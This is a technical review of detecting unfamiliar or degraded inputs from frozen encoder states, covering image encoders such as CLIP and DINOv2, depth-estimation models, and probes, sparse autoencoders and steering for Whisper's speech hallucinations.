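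Here z_T is the point where the path ends, p_T is the Gaussian density, and f is the velocity along the path. The integral adds up how much neighbouring paths spread apart. Bhuyan converts the log-density into r(z), the share of held-out normal images whose density is no higher than that of z. If r(z) is 0.01, only 1% of those images are at least that unusual.

### Different encoders, different changes

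Bhuyan took CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, as the normal data and tested three sorts of change. SVHN consists of house numbers, a wholly different domain. CIFAR-100 has similar photographs of a hundred other categories. CIFAR-10C contains CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of damage, so a detector cannot do well on it just by recognising another collection. The AUROCs were as follows, with k set to 50 for the nearest-neighbour scores:

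| Score | House numbers | Other objects | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, density | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2, density | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-50, density | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
| CLIP, nearest neighbours | 0.930 | 0.911 | 0.921 |
| DINOv2, nearest neighbours | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.867 |
| ResNet-50, nearest neighbours | 0.970 | 0.775 | 0.936 |
| One density model on all three encoders | 0.927 | 0.895 | 0.973 |
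| EncMin2L (combined detector) | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 |

When scored by density, CLIP does best on a new domain, DINOv2 on new kinds of object and ResNet-50 on damage. Bhuyan attributes DINOv2's near-chance result on damage to its training, which aims to produce features that stay the same when a picture is corrupted. But nearest-neighbour scoring of DINOv2's vectors reached 0.867, which complicates this explanation. The vectors did change with the damage, and the density model missed most of the change. Nearest-neighbour scoring also removes ResNet-50's weakness on house numbers, but not its weakness on other objects.

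Bhuyan's more practical claim is that normal data alone can forecast these specialities. The first forecast uses η², the share of the variation in log-density among normal images that their category explains:

η² = (variation between categories) / (total variation).

Bhuyan fitted two density models per encoder, one to the raw vectors and one to rescaled vectors, and used two measures to forecast how the resulting six models would perform. A high value of the first measure, η², means the density model follows fine distinctions between kinds of object, which should help with new kinds. The rank correlation between η² and performance on new kinds of object was 0.77. The second measure, Δμ, is the average drop in log-density after the researcher blurs normal images and adds noise to them. It ranked the six models in exactly the order of their performance on damaged images, from 81 for the weakest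 to 4,171 for the strongest.

The perfect ranking is less surprising than it sounds, because it covers only six models from three encoders and CIFAR-10C also includes blur and noise. Bhuyan warns that the test may not carry over to weather effects or sensor noise, and advises users to run it with the damage they expect.

EncMin2L, the combined detector, takes the lowest r(z) from each encoder's two models, recalibrates it, and then takes the lowest value across the encoders:

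s(x) = min(ê₁, ê₂, ê₃).

The recalibration is necessary because the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages a third instead of a half. A low value from either encoder is then enough to flag an image, so the type of change doesn't need to be known in advance. EncMin2L was the only method in the comparison to reach 0.94 on all three tests. It scored 0.024 higher than the single density model on house numbers and 0.047 higher on other objects, but 0.010 lower on damage. It has fewer than half as many parameters (285 million against 647 million).

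Removing an encoder mainly reduced detection of the kind of abnormal image it was best at detecting. AUROC fell to 0.829 on house numbers without CLIP, to 0.830 on other objects without DINOv2, and to 0.834 on damaged images without ResNet-50. Several of the remaining scores rose slightly, which suggests that adding a detector makes the others less sensitive. Three independent detectors that each raise false alarms on 5% of normal images together raise them on about 14%. To bring the combined rate back to 5%, each detector's rate has to fall to about 1.7%, so each one misses more abnormal images.

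That drawback can outweigh the benefit. When Bhuyan used the more varied CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the combined detector, EncMin2L, fell to 0.806 on house numbers, while CLIP's density model alone scored 0.903. The plain nearest-neighbour score on DINOv2 also beat EncMin2L, scoring 0.881 on house numbers and 0.930 against 0.892 on CIFAR-10 objects. The evidence for combining encoders therefore comes largely from damaged images, which this second experiment left out because Bhuyan had no matching set.

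### What words add, and what they depend on

Lee and colleagues tested the text-based score, treating ImageNet's 1,000 categories as normal. The unfamiliar images showed other species of plants and animals, scenes from two collections, and close-ups of textures. CLIP averaged an AUROC of 0.926, and the best score from a classifier trained on ImageNet averaged 0.878. At a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, CLIP also accepted 33% of the unfamiliar ones, and the classifier accepted 53%.

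Lee and colleagues attribute CLIP's lead to the meaning that language brings. That is plausible, but CLIP also trained on far more pictures, and the comparison doesn't separate the two causes. The results on textures fit their explanation, since a texture has no object to name and CLIP led by only 0.885 to 0.876 there. ALIGN, a similar model from Google, scored 0.990 on unfamiliar species but only 0.821 on textures.

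They then added noise or blur to the test images, both normal and unfamiliar, and the AUROC barely changed for most kinds of damage. This stability is useful for detecting unfamiliar subjects, but it suggests that the score would be poor at distinguishing a clean image from a damaged copy, which they did not test. Bhuyan's density model, by contrast, detected damage in CLIP's vectors with an AUROC of 0.907.

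The wording of the phrases mattered more. When Lee and colleagues replaced the category phrases with synonyms and paraphrases, the AUROC tended to fall further when the new phrases were farther from the originals in the text encoder's space (a correlation of about −0.42). Adding phrases can also hurt. When the normal data were cat and dog breeds, adding "a photo of a pet" to the phrases for unfamiliar things made detection much worse, presumably because every normal picture matches it. The image vectors were the same throughout, so a poor AUROC from this method may reflect the user's choice of words rather than a flaw in the image encoder.

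### Traces of compression and cameras

Image encoders retain differences much subtler than the damage in CIFAR-10C. Training for recognition might be expected to erase such differences, because the category is easier to read when clean and compressed photographs of the same dog get the same vector. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 frozen encoders for traces of processing that people often cannot see.

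Researchers recompressed each training image with one of six JPEG settings, chosen at random, and trained a linear probe to identify the setting from the encoder's vector. Because the settings were random, the probe could not infer them from a picture's content or the collection it came from. With the best CLIP-type encoders, the probe was right more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Accuracy also passed 80% for identifying which of three degrees of sharpening or three degrees of resizing had been applied, where guessing gives 33%. Self-supervised encoders, such as DINOv2, generally did worst.

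Image encoders also register traces of the camera that took a photograph. Ramos and colleagues covered the central 95% of each photograph and kept the photographers in the training and test sets separate, so that the probe couldn't infer the camera from the subject. Probes on every CLIP-type encoder correctly identified which of nine manufacturers made the camera more than 20% of the time from the remaining border, and some passed 30%.

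These traces also affect which images an encoder places close together. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one photograph from each pair to search a collection for the other. Some encoders found the target almost every time when the rest of the collection came from the target's type of camera, but one of these encoders succeeded less than 85% of the time when the rest came from the query's type of camera. A nearest-neighbour monitor is also sensitive to camera type, so its scores could rise simply because users have bought new phones.

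Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Invisible Shortcuts* that the traces survive because recognition training rewards an encoder for ignoring the camera only if the camera is unrelated to the subject. In the web collection they examined, pictures with captions about football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. A trace of the lens is therefore a clue to the subject, and the encoder learns to use it.

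To test this, the researchers recompressed the ImageNet training images. They assigned each category its own JPEG setting, and each picture got its category's setting with probability p and a random one otherwise. When p was zero, a probe on a ResNet-50 trained on these images could barely identify the JPEG setting. As p rose, probes could identify the setting more accurately, along with resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, which the researchers had not manipulated. When p was high, the network became less accurate on ordinary test images but more accurate on test images with the same link between category and JPEG setting, so it was using the compression to recognise objects. When p was 100%, its vectors for pictures from two categories clustered by JPEG setting and hardly at all by category.

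Training can also suppress the traces. Stojnić and colleagues found that randomly blurring the training pictures, shifting their colours and turning some grey sharply reduced both kinds of trace. DINOv2's training includes these steps, which fits its low readings. Other factors matter too, since Ramos and colleagues point out that SigLIP, a CLIP-type model, retains less about JPEG than its relatives even though its training lacks these steps. In Stojnić and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-50 trained with these steps was also better at recognising objects in sketches (30.0% correct, up from 26.4%). A developer who wants an encoder that recognises objects under all conditions will therefore tend to remove the signal that a monitor for damage needs.

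Networks that Stojnić and colleagues had made more sensitive to compression were also better at telling computer-generated pictures from photographs. But detectors of generated images may confuse one abnormality with another. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) describes a pattern of reduced activity in a network's hidden layers when it processes generated images. Moderate blur produced the same pattern in real photographs, but mild blur and JPEG compression at quality 70 did not fully reproduce it.

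### The layers that carry the detail

Stojnić and colleagues tested a ResNet-50, which has five blocks of layers. A probe identified compression and resizing accurately from the second block's output and more accurately from the third's. In the deeper blocks, the probe's accuracy fell if the network was trained on ordinary ImageNet, but kept rising if it was trained on the version with the strong artificial link. Normal recognition training thus discards some of this information late in the encoder, after earlier layers have made it easy to read.

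CLIP and DINOv2 show a similar rise and fall. Blur removes fine detail, which lowers the share of an image's energy at high spatial frequencies. Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, divided the frequencies into 12 bands and trained linear probes to predict each band's share of the energy from the encoder's states at four depths. Predictions from the middle of the network were the most accurate, followed by those from the last layer, the output vector, and the first layer.

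The low starting point is probably an artefact of the method. Kitessa and Zhao averaged the first layer's patch vectors, which are weighted sums of pixel values, whereas energy depends on squares. A linear probe could hardly recover energy from that average, even if the separate patch vectors held every detail. The decline towards the output is more informative. *When MLLMs Meet Compression Distortion* (2025) supports it with visualisations in which edges and textures dominate the shallow layers and most structural detail is gone from the deep ones. CLIP's last step, which shrinks the image vector to the size of the text vectors, loses no more of this information than a random projection to that size would.

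Bhuyan's scores all come from the end of the encoder, so they may understate how well an encoder separates damaged images from clean ones.

### Encoder features against uncertainty in the output

An older study of depth estimation compared the two parts of one model directly. A depth model's encoder turns a photograph into features, and its decoder estimates the distance to the object at each pixel. Hornauer, Holzbock and Belagiannis (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Monocular Depth Estimation*, froze such models and trained a second decoder to rebuild the photograph from the encoder's features, using familiar images only. Their score is the average difference between the photograph x and its reconstruction x̂ over the N pixels, where eⱼ is the largest error among the three colour channels at pixel j:

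s(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ eⱼ.

They compared it with four measures of uncertainty in the estimated depth. One compares two estimates for the same image, one repeats the estimate with parts of the network randomly switched off, and two are trained to predict the size of the error. The table gives the best of the four in each test. KITTI contains German street scenes, and NYU contains indoor scenes.

| Depth model and normal data | Unfamiliar images | Encoder features | Best output measure |
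|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2, NYU | Outdoor scenes | 0.748 | 0.773 |
| Pixelformer, NYU | Outdoor scenes | 0.932 | 0.881 |
| Monodepth2, KITTI | Indoor scenes | 0.994 | 0.974 |
| Monodepth2, KITTI | Indian roads | 0.893 | 0.596 |
| Monodepth2, KITTI | Synthetic streets | 0.994 | 0.760 |
| MonoViT, KITTI | Indoor scenes | 0.997 | 0.942 |
| MonoViT, KITTI | Indian roads | 0.960 | 0.642 |
| MonoViT, KITTI | Synthetic streets | 0.975 | 0.680 |

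The encoder-based score did better in seven of the eight comparisons, with the largest margins where the unfamiliar images also showed streets. The table makes the output measures look better than they are, because no single one was reliably the best. The output measure that did best with Monodepth2 on NYU scored only 0.26 to 0.41 with the same model on KITTI, so it usually gave higher uncertainty for familiar streets than for unfamiliar images. Yet Monodepth2 did make larger errors on unfamiliar images, with its average relative error rising from 9% to 31% on synthetic streets.

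The comparison somewhat favoured the rebuilding decoder, which was trained specifically to represent normal images and whose score could draw on the original photograph, while most of the output measures were designed to express noise in the data. Much of the signal came from colour, since the decoder rebuilt the outlines of unfamiliar scenes but got their colours wrong. The encoder didn't have to be frozen, as training the rebuilding decoder together with the depth model gave similar average AUROCs (0.986 instead of 0.960 for Monodepth2, and 0.942 instead of 0.977 for MonoViT). But the method did need features learned for depth estimation. When Hornauer and colleagues trained an encoder and decoder from scratch just to rebuild pictures, the system rebuilt unfamiliar ones as well as familiar ones, and the average AUROC fell to 0.52 with one architecture and 0.35 with the other.

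### When different images share a vector

No score computed from z alone can distinguish two images that have the same vector. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, show by counting that such pairs must exist. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values of 8 bits each, about 1.2 million bits. The summary vector of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, has 512 numbers of 32 bits each, or 16,384 bits. There are far more possible images than possible vectors, so many images must share a vector.

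The counting argument does not show that anyone will encounter such a pair, and ordinary photographs rarely come close to forming one. But Liang and colleagues produced near-matches deliberately by slightly altering a chest X-ray, a lung scan and a picture of random noise until their vectors nearly matched those of ordinary photographs, including one of Santa Claus. A standard detector based on the classifier's confidence then scored an AUROC of 0.50 on the noise images and about 0.64 on the medical ones.

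The counting argument applies to a single summary vector, but a vision-language model usually passes on one vector for every image patch. For CLIP's large encoder at this image size, that makes 256 vectors of 1,024 numbers, or about 8.4 million bits, which is more than the image itself contains. Two different images therefore need not produce the same set of vectors, though some may still produce nearly the same set, which is enough for an attacker.

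Comparing a reconstruction with the original picture, as Hornauer and colleagues did, avoids the problem in principle. If an X-ray and the picture of Santa Claus have the same features, the decoder rebuilds the same image from both, and that image cannot resemble both originals. Liang and colleagues note, however, that some systems rebuild unfamiliar images well, and that a pixel-by-pixel comparison can produce a large error when a heart in a scan has changed shape only slightly.

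## Speech recognition: what Whisper's encoder registers

Most of the image studies tested encoders with no language decoder attached. Whisper has one, so researchers can test whether the encoder's states for a clip of pure noise predict whether the decoder will invent a sentence. The result depends on what they count as an error, and the most detailed study defined errors using Whisper's own filter.

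### Whisper's filter for audio without speech

OpenAI trained Whisper's encoder and decoder together on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the web. The two parts have the same number of layers, 12 each in the small model and 32 each in the large one. The decoder predicts a few control tokens before any words. The first either identifies the language or marks the segment as containing no speech, and p is the probability of the no-speech token.

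Radford and colleagues found that p alone did not identify speechless segments well enough. They combined it with the average log-probability of the T tokens in the transcript,

l = (1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, audio),

which measures the decoder's confidence in its own text and exists only once the text is complete. By default, Whisper discards a segment if p is above 0.6 and l is below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.37. On seven collections of long recordings, adding this rule reduced the average word error rate from 10.6% to 10.2%.

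Whisper discards a segment only when the no-speech probability is high and the average log-probability of the text, l, is below −1, so a hallucination that fails either condition stays in the transcript. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala list "thank you" as Whisper's transcript of a jackhammer. Suppose the decoder gives that clip a no-speech probability of 0.9 but gives the two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8. Then l is about −0.29, and Whisper keeps the text. Aparin and colleagues point out that hallucinations often meet neither condition, because the decoder gives the words high probabilities and the no-speech token a low one.

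### Background sound in speech encoders

Gong, Khurana and colleagues (2023) found in *Whisper-AT* that Whisper's encoder keeps information about noise, although engineers had commonly assumed that a recogniser copes with noise by discarding it. They froze the large model, gave it ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 five-second recordings of 50 kinds of sound, and trained a linear layer on each of the 32 encoder layers to identify the kind of sound. Accuracy stayed high through Whisper's last layer but fell in the deeper layers of the other recognisers they tested. A classifier on the last layer's time-averaged states was right 87% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing, although OpenAI had trained Whisper on transcripts and never on sound labels.

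The car horn that Whisper transcribed as "the train is coming up" comes from the same collection. In Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's tests, the large-v3 model produced text for 44% of the held-out ESC-50 clips. Gong and colleagues used an earlier large model, so the two figures come from different networks. Still, they suggest that the encoder's states often contain enough information to identify a horn even when the decoder outputs a sentence.

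Gong and colleagues also proposed that Whisper recognises speech "conditioned" on the type of noise. They mixed each of 50 kinds of sound into speech and measured how much the word error rate rose as the sound got louder. The error rate tended to rise less for sounds that a probe could identify well, with exceptions that they attribute to noises that overlap heavily with speech. This correlation shows that a probe can read information about the sound, but not that Whisper uses it, because they did not change that information and check whether the transcript changed.

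Glazer and colleagues reported a similar result for speech in poor conditions. Their probe on layer 27 of the large-v3 encoder separated clean from noisy speech with 90% accuracy. But the labels came from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings that its makers divided into "clean" and "other" parts by how hard each speaker was to transcribe, so the probe may have learned accents or reading styles as well as noise.

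Some speech encoders lose much of this information by their last layer. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined two English recognisers from NVIDIA that use the Conformer, an encoder that combines attention with convolution. One, a CTC model, converts each encoder state directly into a piece of text. The other, a transducer, adds a small network that keeps track of the text so far. Near the start of both encoders, a probe could identify which of six conditions a recording had, including clean, clipped, phone-quality and reverberant, with 98% accuracy. At the last layer, accuracy was only 38% in the CTC model and 42% in the transducer, compared with 17% for guessing. Over the last three layers of the CTC model, a probe's accuracy at reading letters rose from 81% to 99%.

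A monitor that reads only the last layer would therefore miss much of the damage in these two models, as it would in many image encoders. One plausible reason for the contrast with Whisper is that the CTC model has no real decoder, so its encoder has to finish turning sound into letters. In Whisper, the 32 decoder layers can do part of that work.

*Probing Layer-Wise Robustness and Sensitivity of Speech Enhancement Models* (2025) examines MUSE, a model that removes noise and echo from recordings rather than transcribing them. As the input got worse, the encoder's states remained similar to those for clean speech, while the decoder's states changed a great deal. However, the study measured overall similarity, which can stay high even when the states differ in a small, consistent way that a linear probe could detect.

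### Splitting the encoder's states into features

A single number in Whisper's internal state usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes the state hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, small network that rewrites the state as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. It computes

z = σ(W₁h + b₁)  and  ĥ = W₂z + b₂,

where h is the state, z is the long list, and σ sets all but the largest entries to zero. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible. Each entry of z is called a feature, and the hope is that it stands for one recognisable thing. For the small Whisper model, h has 768 numbers and z has 6,144, about 50 of which are active at any moment. For the large model, the figures are 1,280 and 10,240.

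In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on every encoder layer of Whisper and of HuBERT, another speech model, using 2,800 hours of speech, music and everyday sounds. They found features that respond to laughter, and an automatic captioning system described others as "ringing alarms" and "birds chirping". Most of the Whisper features that responded to everyday sounds also responded to music, so few responded to everyday sounds alone. For two-way tasks such as distinguishing clean from noisy speech, 10 to 150 features carried most of the relevant information.

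The researchers had to remove about 2,000 features to erase all information about a speaker's accent. When they retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, more than half of the features reappeared, but many did not. So although features are a convenient way to read or edit the state, they may not be units that Whisper itself uses.

### Forecasting hallucinations from the encoder

In their later study, Aparin and colleagues used both kinds of representation to predict which noise clips would make Whisper hallucinate. They trained on 61,896 clips from MUSAN (assorted noises), WHAM! and FSD50K (sound events), and tested on 26,963 clips from other parts of WHAM! and FSD50K and from UrbanSound8K (city sounds). They labelled a clip as hallucinated if p was below 0.6 or l was above −1, meaning Whisper's filter would let the output through.

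For each encoder layer, the researchers averaged the raw states over time and trained a logistic-regression probe on the averages. They did the same with the sparse features, averaging only the active values. The table gives AUROCs for large-v3, averaged over all 32 layers, with raw states first and sparse features second.

| Training clips | City sounds | Background noise | Sound events | All test clips |
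|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSAN | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.55 | 0.57 / 0.61 | 0.62 / 0.65 |
| WHAM! | 0.74 / 0.75 | 0.78 / 0.73 | 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.63 / 0.68 |
| FSD50K | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.72 / 0.62 | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.77 / 0.78 |
| All three | 0.80 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.77 / 0.80 |

The AUROC rose with depth and was highest in the last few layers, so these averages understate how well the best probes performed. The raw-state scores in the last two rows are identical in every column, which may be a copying error. For the small model, the scores on all test clips were 0.76 with raw states and 0.74 with features. The 50 to 100 most informative features alone gave nearly the same AUROC as the full set. The paper's conclusion gives this number as 10 to 25, which is closer to what the researchers later used for steering.

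The scores on all test clips may partly reflect differences between the collections. Large-v3 hallucinated on 95% of the city sounds, 92% of the background noise and 75% of the sound events. A probe that identified only a clip's collection, and ranked the collections by hallucination rate, would reach an AUROC of about 0.70. For the small model, whose rates differ less, it would reach 0.59. The scores within each collection are better evidence, and with the full training data they range from 0.72 to 0.87 for large-v3. The probes also transferred unevenly. Those trained only on background noise scored 0.78 on other background noise but only 0.59 on sound events.

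The labels also affect what the probe learns. The labelling rule uses only p and l and does not check whether the transcript contains any words. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala instead discarded every clip with a no-speech probability above 0.6 and counted the non-empty transcripts that remained. On city sounds, the small model's hallucination rate was 67% under the labelling rule and 12% under their method, while large-v3's was 95% and 76%. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) counts any non-empty transcript. A probe trained on one set of labels may therefore predict another poorly.

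Both p and l come from the decoder, and only about 4% of the test clips are labeled as speech, music or human sounds. The probe therefore predicts how the decoder will behave on a particular noise, and its prediction is available before the decoder starts.

That does not show that the encoder causes the hallucination. Aparin and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the decoder always chooses the most probable token, so the same encoder output always leads to the same transcript and the same values of p and l. The label is therefore a fixed function of the encoder's output, whether the encoder or the decoder is at fault, and a classifier that copied the decoder exactly would predict it perfectly. The encoder's output had to contain the information, and Aparin and colleagues discovered that a weighted sum of averaged states recovers a good part of it.

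The better scores in later encoder layers do not identify where the signal first arises, because the data-processing inequality also holds from one layer to the next.

### Steering the encoder

Aparin and colleagues then changed the encoder's states to see whether the hallucinations would stop. Their simpler method subtracts the average state for hallucinated clips from the average state for correctly rejected ones to get a direction v. While Whisper runs, the method adds αv to every state in one layer, where α sets the strength of the change.

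The second method edits the sparse features. It takes the k features with the largest weights in the probe and pushes each away from hallucination:

z′ⱼ = zⱼ + α sⱼ z̄ⱼ.

Here z̄ⱼ is the feature's average value, and sⱼ is −1 if the feature makes hallucination more likely, +1 if it makes it less likely, and 0 if it is not among the chosen k. With α at 5, a feature that promotes hallucination and averages 0.2 is lowered by 1.0 at every point in the recording. The autoencoder then turns z′ back into an ordinary state. The researchers also tried multiplying the features, but that cannot change a feature whose value is zero. Adding worked better when k was small.

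The table shows the share of all noise clips that Whisper's filter let through, and the error rates on real speech, measured by word for English and by character for Chinese. All figures are percentages.

| Model and steering | Noise clips let through | English, LibriSpeech clean / other | Chinese, FLEURS / AISHELL-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, none | 72.63 | 3.50 / 10.28 | 21.96 / 26.98 |
| Small, raw states, layer 12 | 65.55 | 3.53 / 8.75 | 32.25 / 32.95 |
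| Small, features, layer 12 | 14.11 | 4.45 / 11.34 | 79.01 / 92.98 |
| Large-v3, none | 86.88 | 2.11 / 4.02 | 9.29 / 10.54 |
| Large-v3, raw states, layer 32 | 82.37 | 4.11 / 6.73 | 5.62 / 14.21 |
| Large-v3, features, layer 32 | 29.03 | 2.38 / 4.87 | 42.87 / 39.27 |
| Large-v3, features, layers 26 and 32 | 27.33 | 3.70 / 7.58 | 59.92 / 66.24 |

Steering the features worked far better than steering the raw states. Aparin and colleagues describe the loss in English accuracy as small. That is fair for the small model and for layer 32 of the large one, but English errors nearly doubled at the setting that produced the headline figure of 27.33%. Steering layer 26 as well lowered the hallucination rate by less than two more percentage points, so steering layer 32 alone looks like the better choice.

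In Chinese, the steered models became nearly unusable. The researchers suggest that the autoencoder distorts Chinese because its training data contained no Chinese speech. A control supports this explanation, since passing the large model's states through the autoencoder without steering roughly doubled Chinese errors, averaged over the layers. But errors on both Chinese collections also rose when the researchers steered the small model's raw states without the autoencoder, so the steering direction itself seems to interfere with Chinese.

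The same control lowered the share of noise clips let through from 86.88% to 78.73%, so some of the benefit comes from imperfect reconstruction rather than from the chosen features. Steering also moves those features by three to five times their average value, which probably gives the decoder states that were rare in its training. Moving the states equally far in a random direction would show how much the choice of features matters, but the paper doesn't report this test.

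An earlier experiment in *AudioSAE* shows how narrow the usable range of steering strengths can be. The researchers labelled clips by no-speech probability alone, with a threshold of 0.5. Steering 100 features of the small model reduced false detections of speech from 37% to 11% and raised the word error rate on clean English only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the strength nearly eliminated false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%.

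The steering results are also weak evidence of which layer matters most. In the small model, steering layer 11 let 38% of noise clips through, compared with 14% for layer 12, the last layer. But Aparin and colleagues tuned α and k on the last layer and used the same values for the others, which favours the last layer.

### Whether the fault lies in the encoder

Aparin and colleagues argue from their success with steering that hallucinations are "not only a decoder-level generation issue" and are already reflected in the encoder's states. The encoder's states do reflect hallucinations, but steering cannot show whether the encoder or the decoder causes them. The decoder receives the sound only through the encoder, so a large enough change to the encoder's output can alter the transcript even if the encoder is working correctly. Replacing the recording with silence might also stop a hallucination,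 but that wouldn't show that the recording was faulty.

Editing decoder states also reduces hallucinations, and *Calm-Whisper* reduces them by retraining a few of the decoder's attention heads. The retraining result suggests that the encoder's output already contained enough information for a better decoder to reject most noise clips.

Sayed and colleagues tested what happens when the encoder fails by skipping one layer at a time in their two Conformer models. They counted the transcripts that diverged from the reference, nearly always because they shared no four-word sequence with it. Skipping a middle layer raised the share of diverged transcripts by at most 8.5 percentage points, while skipping the last layer raised it by an average of 97 points in the CTC model and 71 in the transducer.

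A language model classified a sample of the outputs as 87% garbled fragments for the CTC model and 98% repetition loops for the transducer. None were fluent invented sentences, so in these models a broken encoder is not enough to produce the kind of hallucination Whisper is known for. But the CTC model has no component that models how words follow one another, and the transducer has only a small one. Whisper's decoder is a much stronger language model, so the same damage to its encoder could well produce fluent sentences.

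## Speech recognition: what Whisper's decoder registers

Glazer and colleagues found that Whisper's decoder can write fluent but invented sentences when it receives deficient encoder states. They skipped the top layers of the encoder by taking the states of an earlier layer, applying the encoder's final normalisation and passing the result to the decoder. States from the first 20 or so of the 32 layers mostly produced nothing or a lone punctuation mark. States from layers 20 to 27 sometimes produced a grammatical sentence that began like the recording and then diverged from it. For a recording that starts "Yes, I need repose", layer 26 gave "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". Layers 27 to 30 often led to endless repetition, and only the last two layers gave fluent, correct transcripts. The decoder's own states could still provide a warning if they differ when it writes an invented sentence.

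### Probes at the end of the transcript

Glazer and colleagues used probes to separate speech from non-speech in the decoder of Whisper large-v3. They used 400 clips of each kind and focused on noise that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. The probes made no mistakes from layer 10 to layer 28 and were still right 99.17% of the time at layer 31. Whisper had therefore written words for clips that a simple classifier could recognise as noise from the decoder's states.

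This result is less striking because the researchers probed the state at the final token, which depends on the finished text as well as the sound. Their speech clips are people reading aloud, whereas the text Whisper invents for noise tends to be short stock phrases. In *Calm-Whisper*'s tests, Whisper transcribed 55% of city sounds as "so". A probe that only distinguished "so" from a line of a novel would also do very well. This adds to the problem that the two classes came from different collections.

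They used a second probe to look for bad transcripts. They ran each model on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings, took 150 transcripts without errors and the 200 with the highest word error rates, and read the state at the end-of-text token. The probe's accuracy peaked at 93.4% for Whisper and 70.2% for Qwen2-Audio, the chat model that uses the same encoder. On Common Voice, another collection of read sentences, the figures were 88.1% and 83.6%. This time they checked that good and bad transcripts were equally long.

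The samples are small. The paper describes these 350 transcripts as a set of 400, but most of its reported accuracies are consistent with a set of 300, with 90 held out for testing. On 90 cases, an accuracy of 93.4% means about six mistakes, with an uncertainty range of roughly 86% to 97%. Layer 22, the best, has no clear lead, since the other listed layers from layer 10 on scored between 87.8% and 93.2%. Large-v3 gets only about 2% of the words in these recordings wrong, so many of the 200 worst transcripts probably contain a misheard word or two and nothing invented. The researchers picked good and bad transcripts separately for each model, so the gap between Whisper and Qwen2-Audio may partly reflect different recordings.

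The decoder probe needs the end-of-text token, which exists only after generation, so a monitor could use it to withhold a finished transcript but not to stop Whisper from generating one. Glazer and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as enabling real-time quality prediction. Their encoder probe for noisy recordings, which is 90.0% accurate, could run before the first word is generated. But the two probes predict different labels, so their accuracies don't show whether the encoder or the decoder carries the stronger signal.

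### Invented words in real speech

*HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test built from recorded company earnings calls. Two annotators listened to each clip and marked any transcribed text with no phonetic counterpart in the audio, and a third settled disagreements. The test covers 3,611 clips and seven recognisers. The researchers chose the clips on which the recognisers disagreed most, so hallucinations are far more common than in ordinary use, appearing in 23.8% of large-v3's transcripts. They also removed clips without speech, so the test measures words invented during speech.

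When they repeated the end-of-text probe on this data, it reached 87.1% accuracy, which sounds close to the earlier results. But the published scores imply that only about 15% of large-v3's test transcripts contained hallucinations, so a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 85% of the time. A better measure here is F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged transcripts that are hallucinated) and recall R (the share of hallucinated transcripts that the detector flags):

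F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

With a precision of 57.8% and a recall of 49.1%, the probe's F1 was 53.1%.

*From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) uses the same labels to compare several detectors for large-v3. One detector used the three scores that Whisper itself computes: the no-speech probability, the average log-probability, and a compression ratio that rises when the text is repetitive. "Text features" are measures such as speaking rate and, where a correct transcript is available, word error rate.

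| Detector | Needs the correct transcript | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper's three scores | No | 23.6% | – |
| Text features without a reference | No | 37.7% | – |
| Decoder states, sequence classifier | No | 62.1% | 0.850 |
| Text features with a reference | Yes | 62.8% | 0.878 |
| Text features and decoder states combined | Yes | 68.3% | 0.900 |

Flagging every transcript would give a precision of 15%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 26%, so Whisper's own scores did slightly worse than no detector at all. The combined detector is the best, but it cannot run on live audio, where nobody has the correct transcript yet. The sequence classifier is a small network that reads the decoder's states for the whole transcript forwards and backwards, so it too has to wait for the end. (The paper's prose gives its test AUROC as 0.876, but that is the cross-validation figure.)

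Simple probes were most accurate in the middle of the decoder, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.82 around layers 14 to 16. Probes on the first six layers and the last five were markedly less accurate. One likely reason for the late drop is that the last layers mostly prepare the next word. When Glazer and colleagues converted each layer's state into word probabilities, the probability of the word Whisper finally chose stayed low until about layer 20 and then rose sharply.

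Averaging states over the transcript worked better than taking their maximum, which suggests that the difference is spread across many tokens. Jasiński and colleagues also compared the outputs of self-attention (which relates the text written so far to itself), cross-attention and the whole layer. All three gave nearly the same AUROC, so the signal is not concentrated in cross-attention, where the sound enters the decoder. They did not probe the encoder, so their results don't show whether its states would have predicted the same hallucinations before the decoder wrote any text.

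About 12% of the hallucinations were not detected by the text features, the decoder states or a language model that compared the transcripts. Almost all of these were single small words such as "was".

### Signals while the decoder is writing

*NPUsper* (2026) describes a system that runs Whisper on phones and uses cross-attention to check each token for hallucination as the decoder produces it. In a correct transcript, cross-attention moves forward through the recording. The system compares the last layer's attention for the new token with that for the previous one to find which moment in the audio gained attention and which lost it. If the moment that gained attention comes before the one that lost it, attention has jumped backwards, and the system treats the token as hallucinated and stops. This rule needs no training or threshold.

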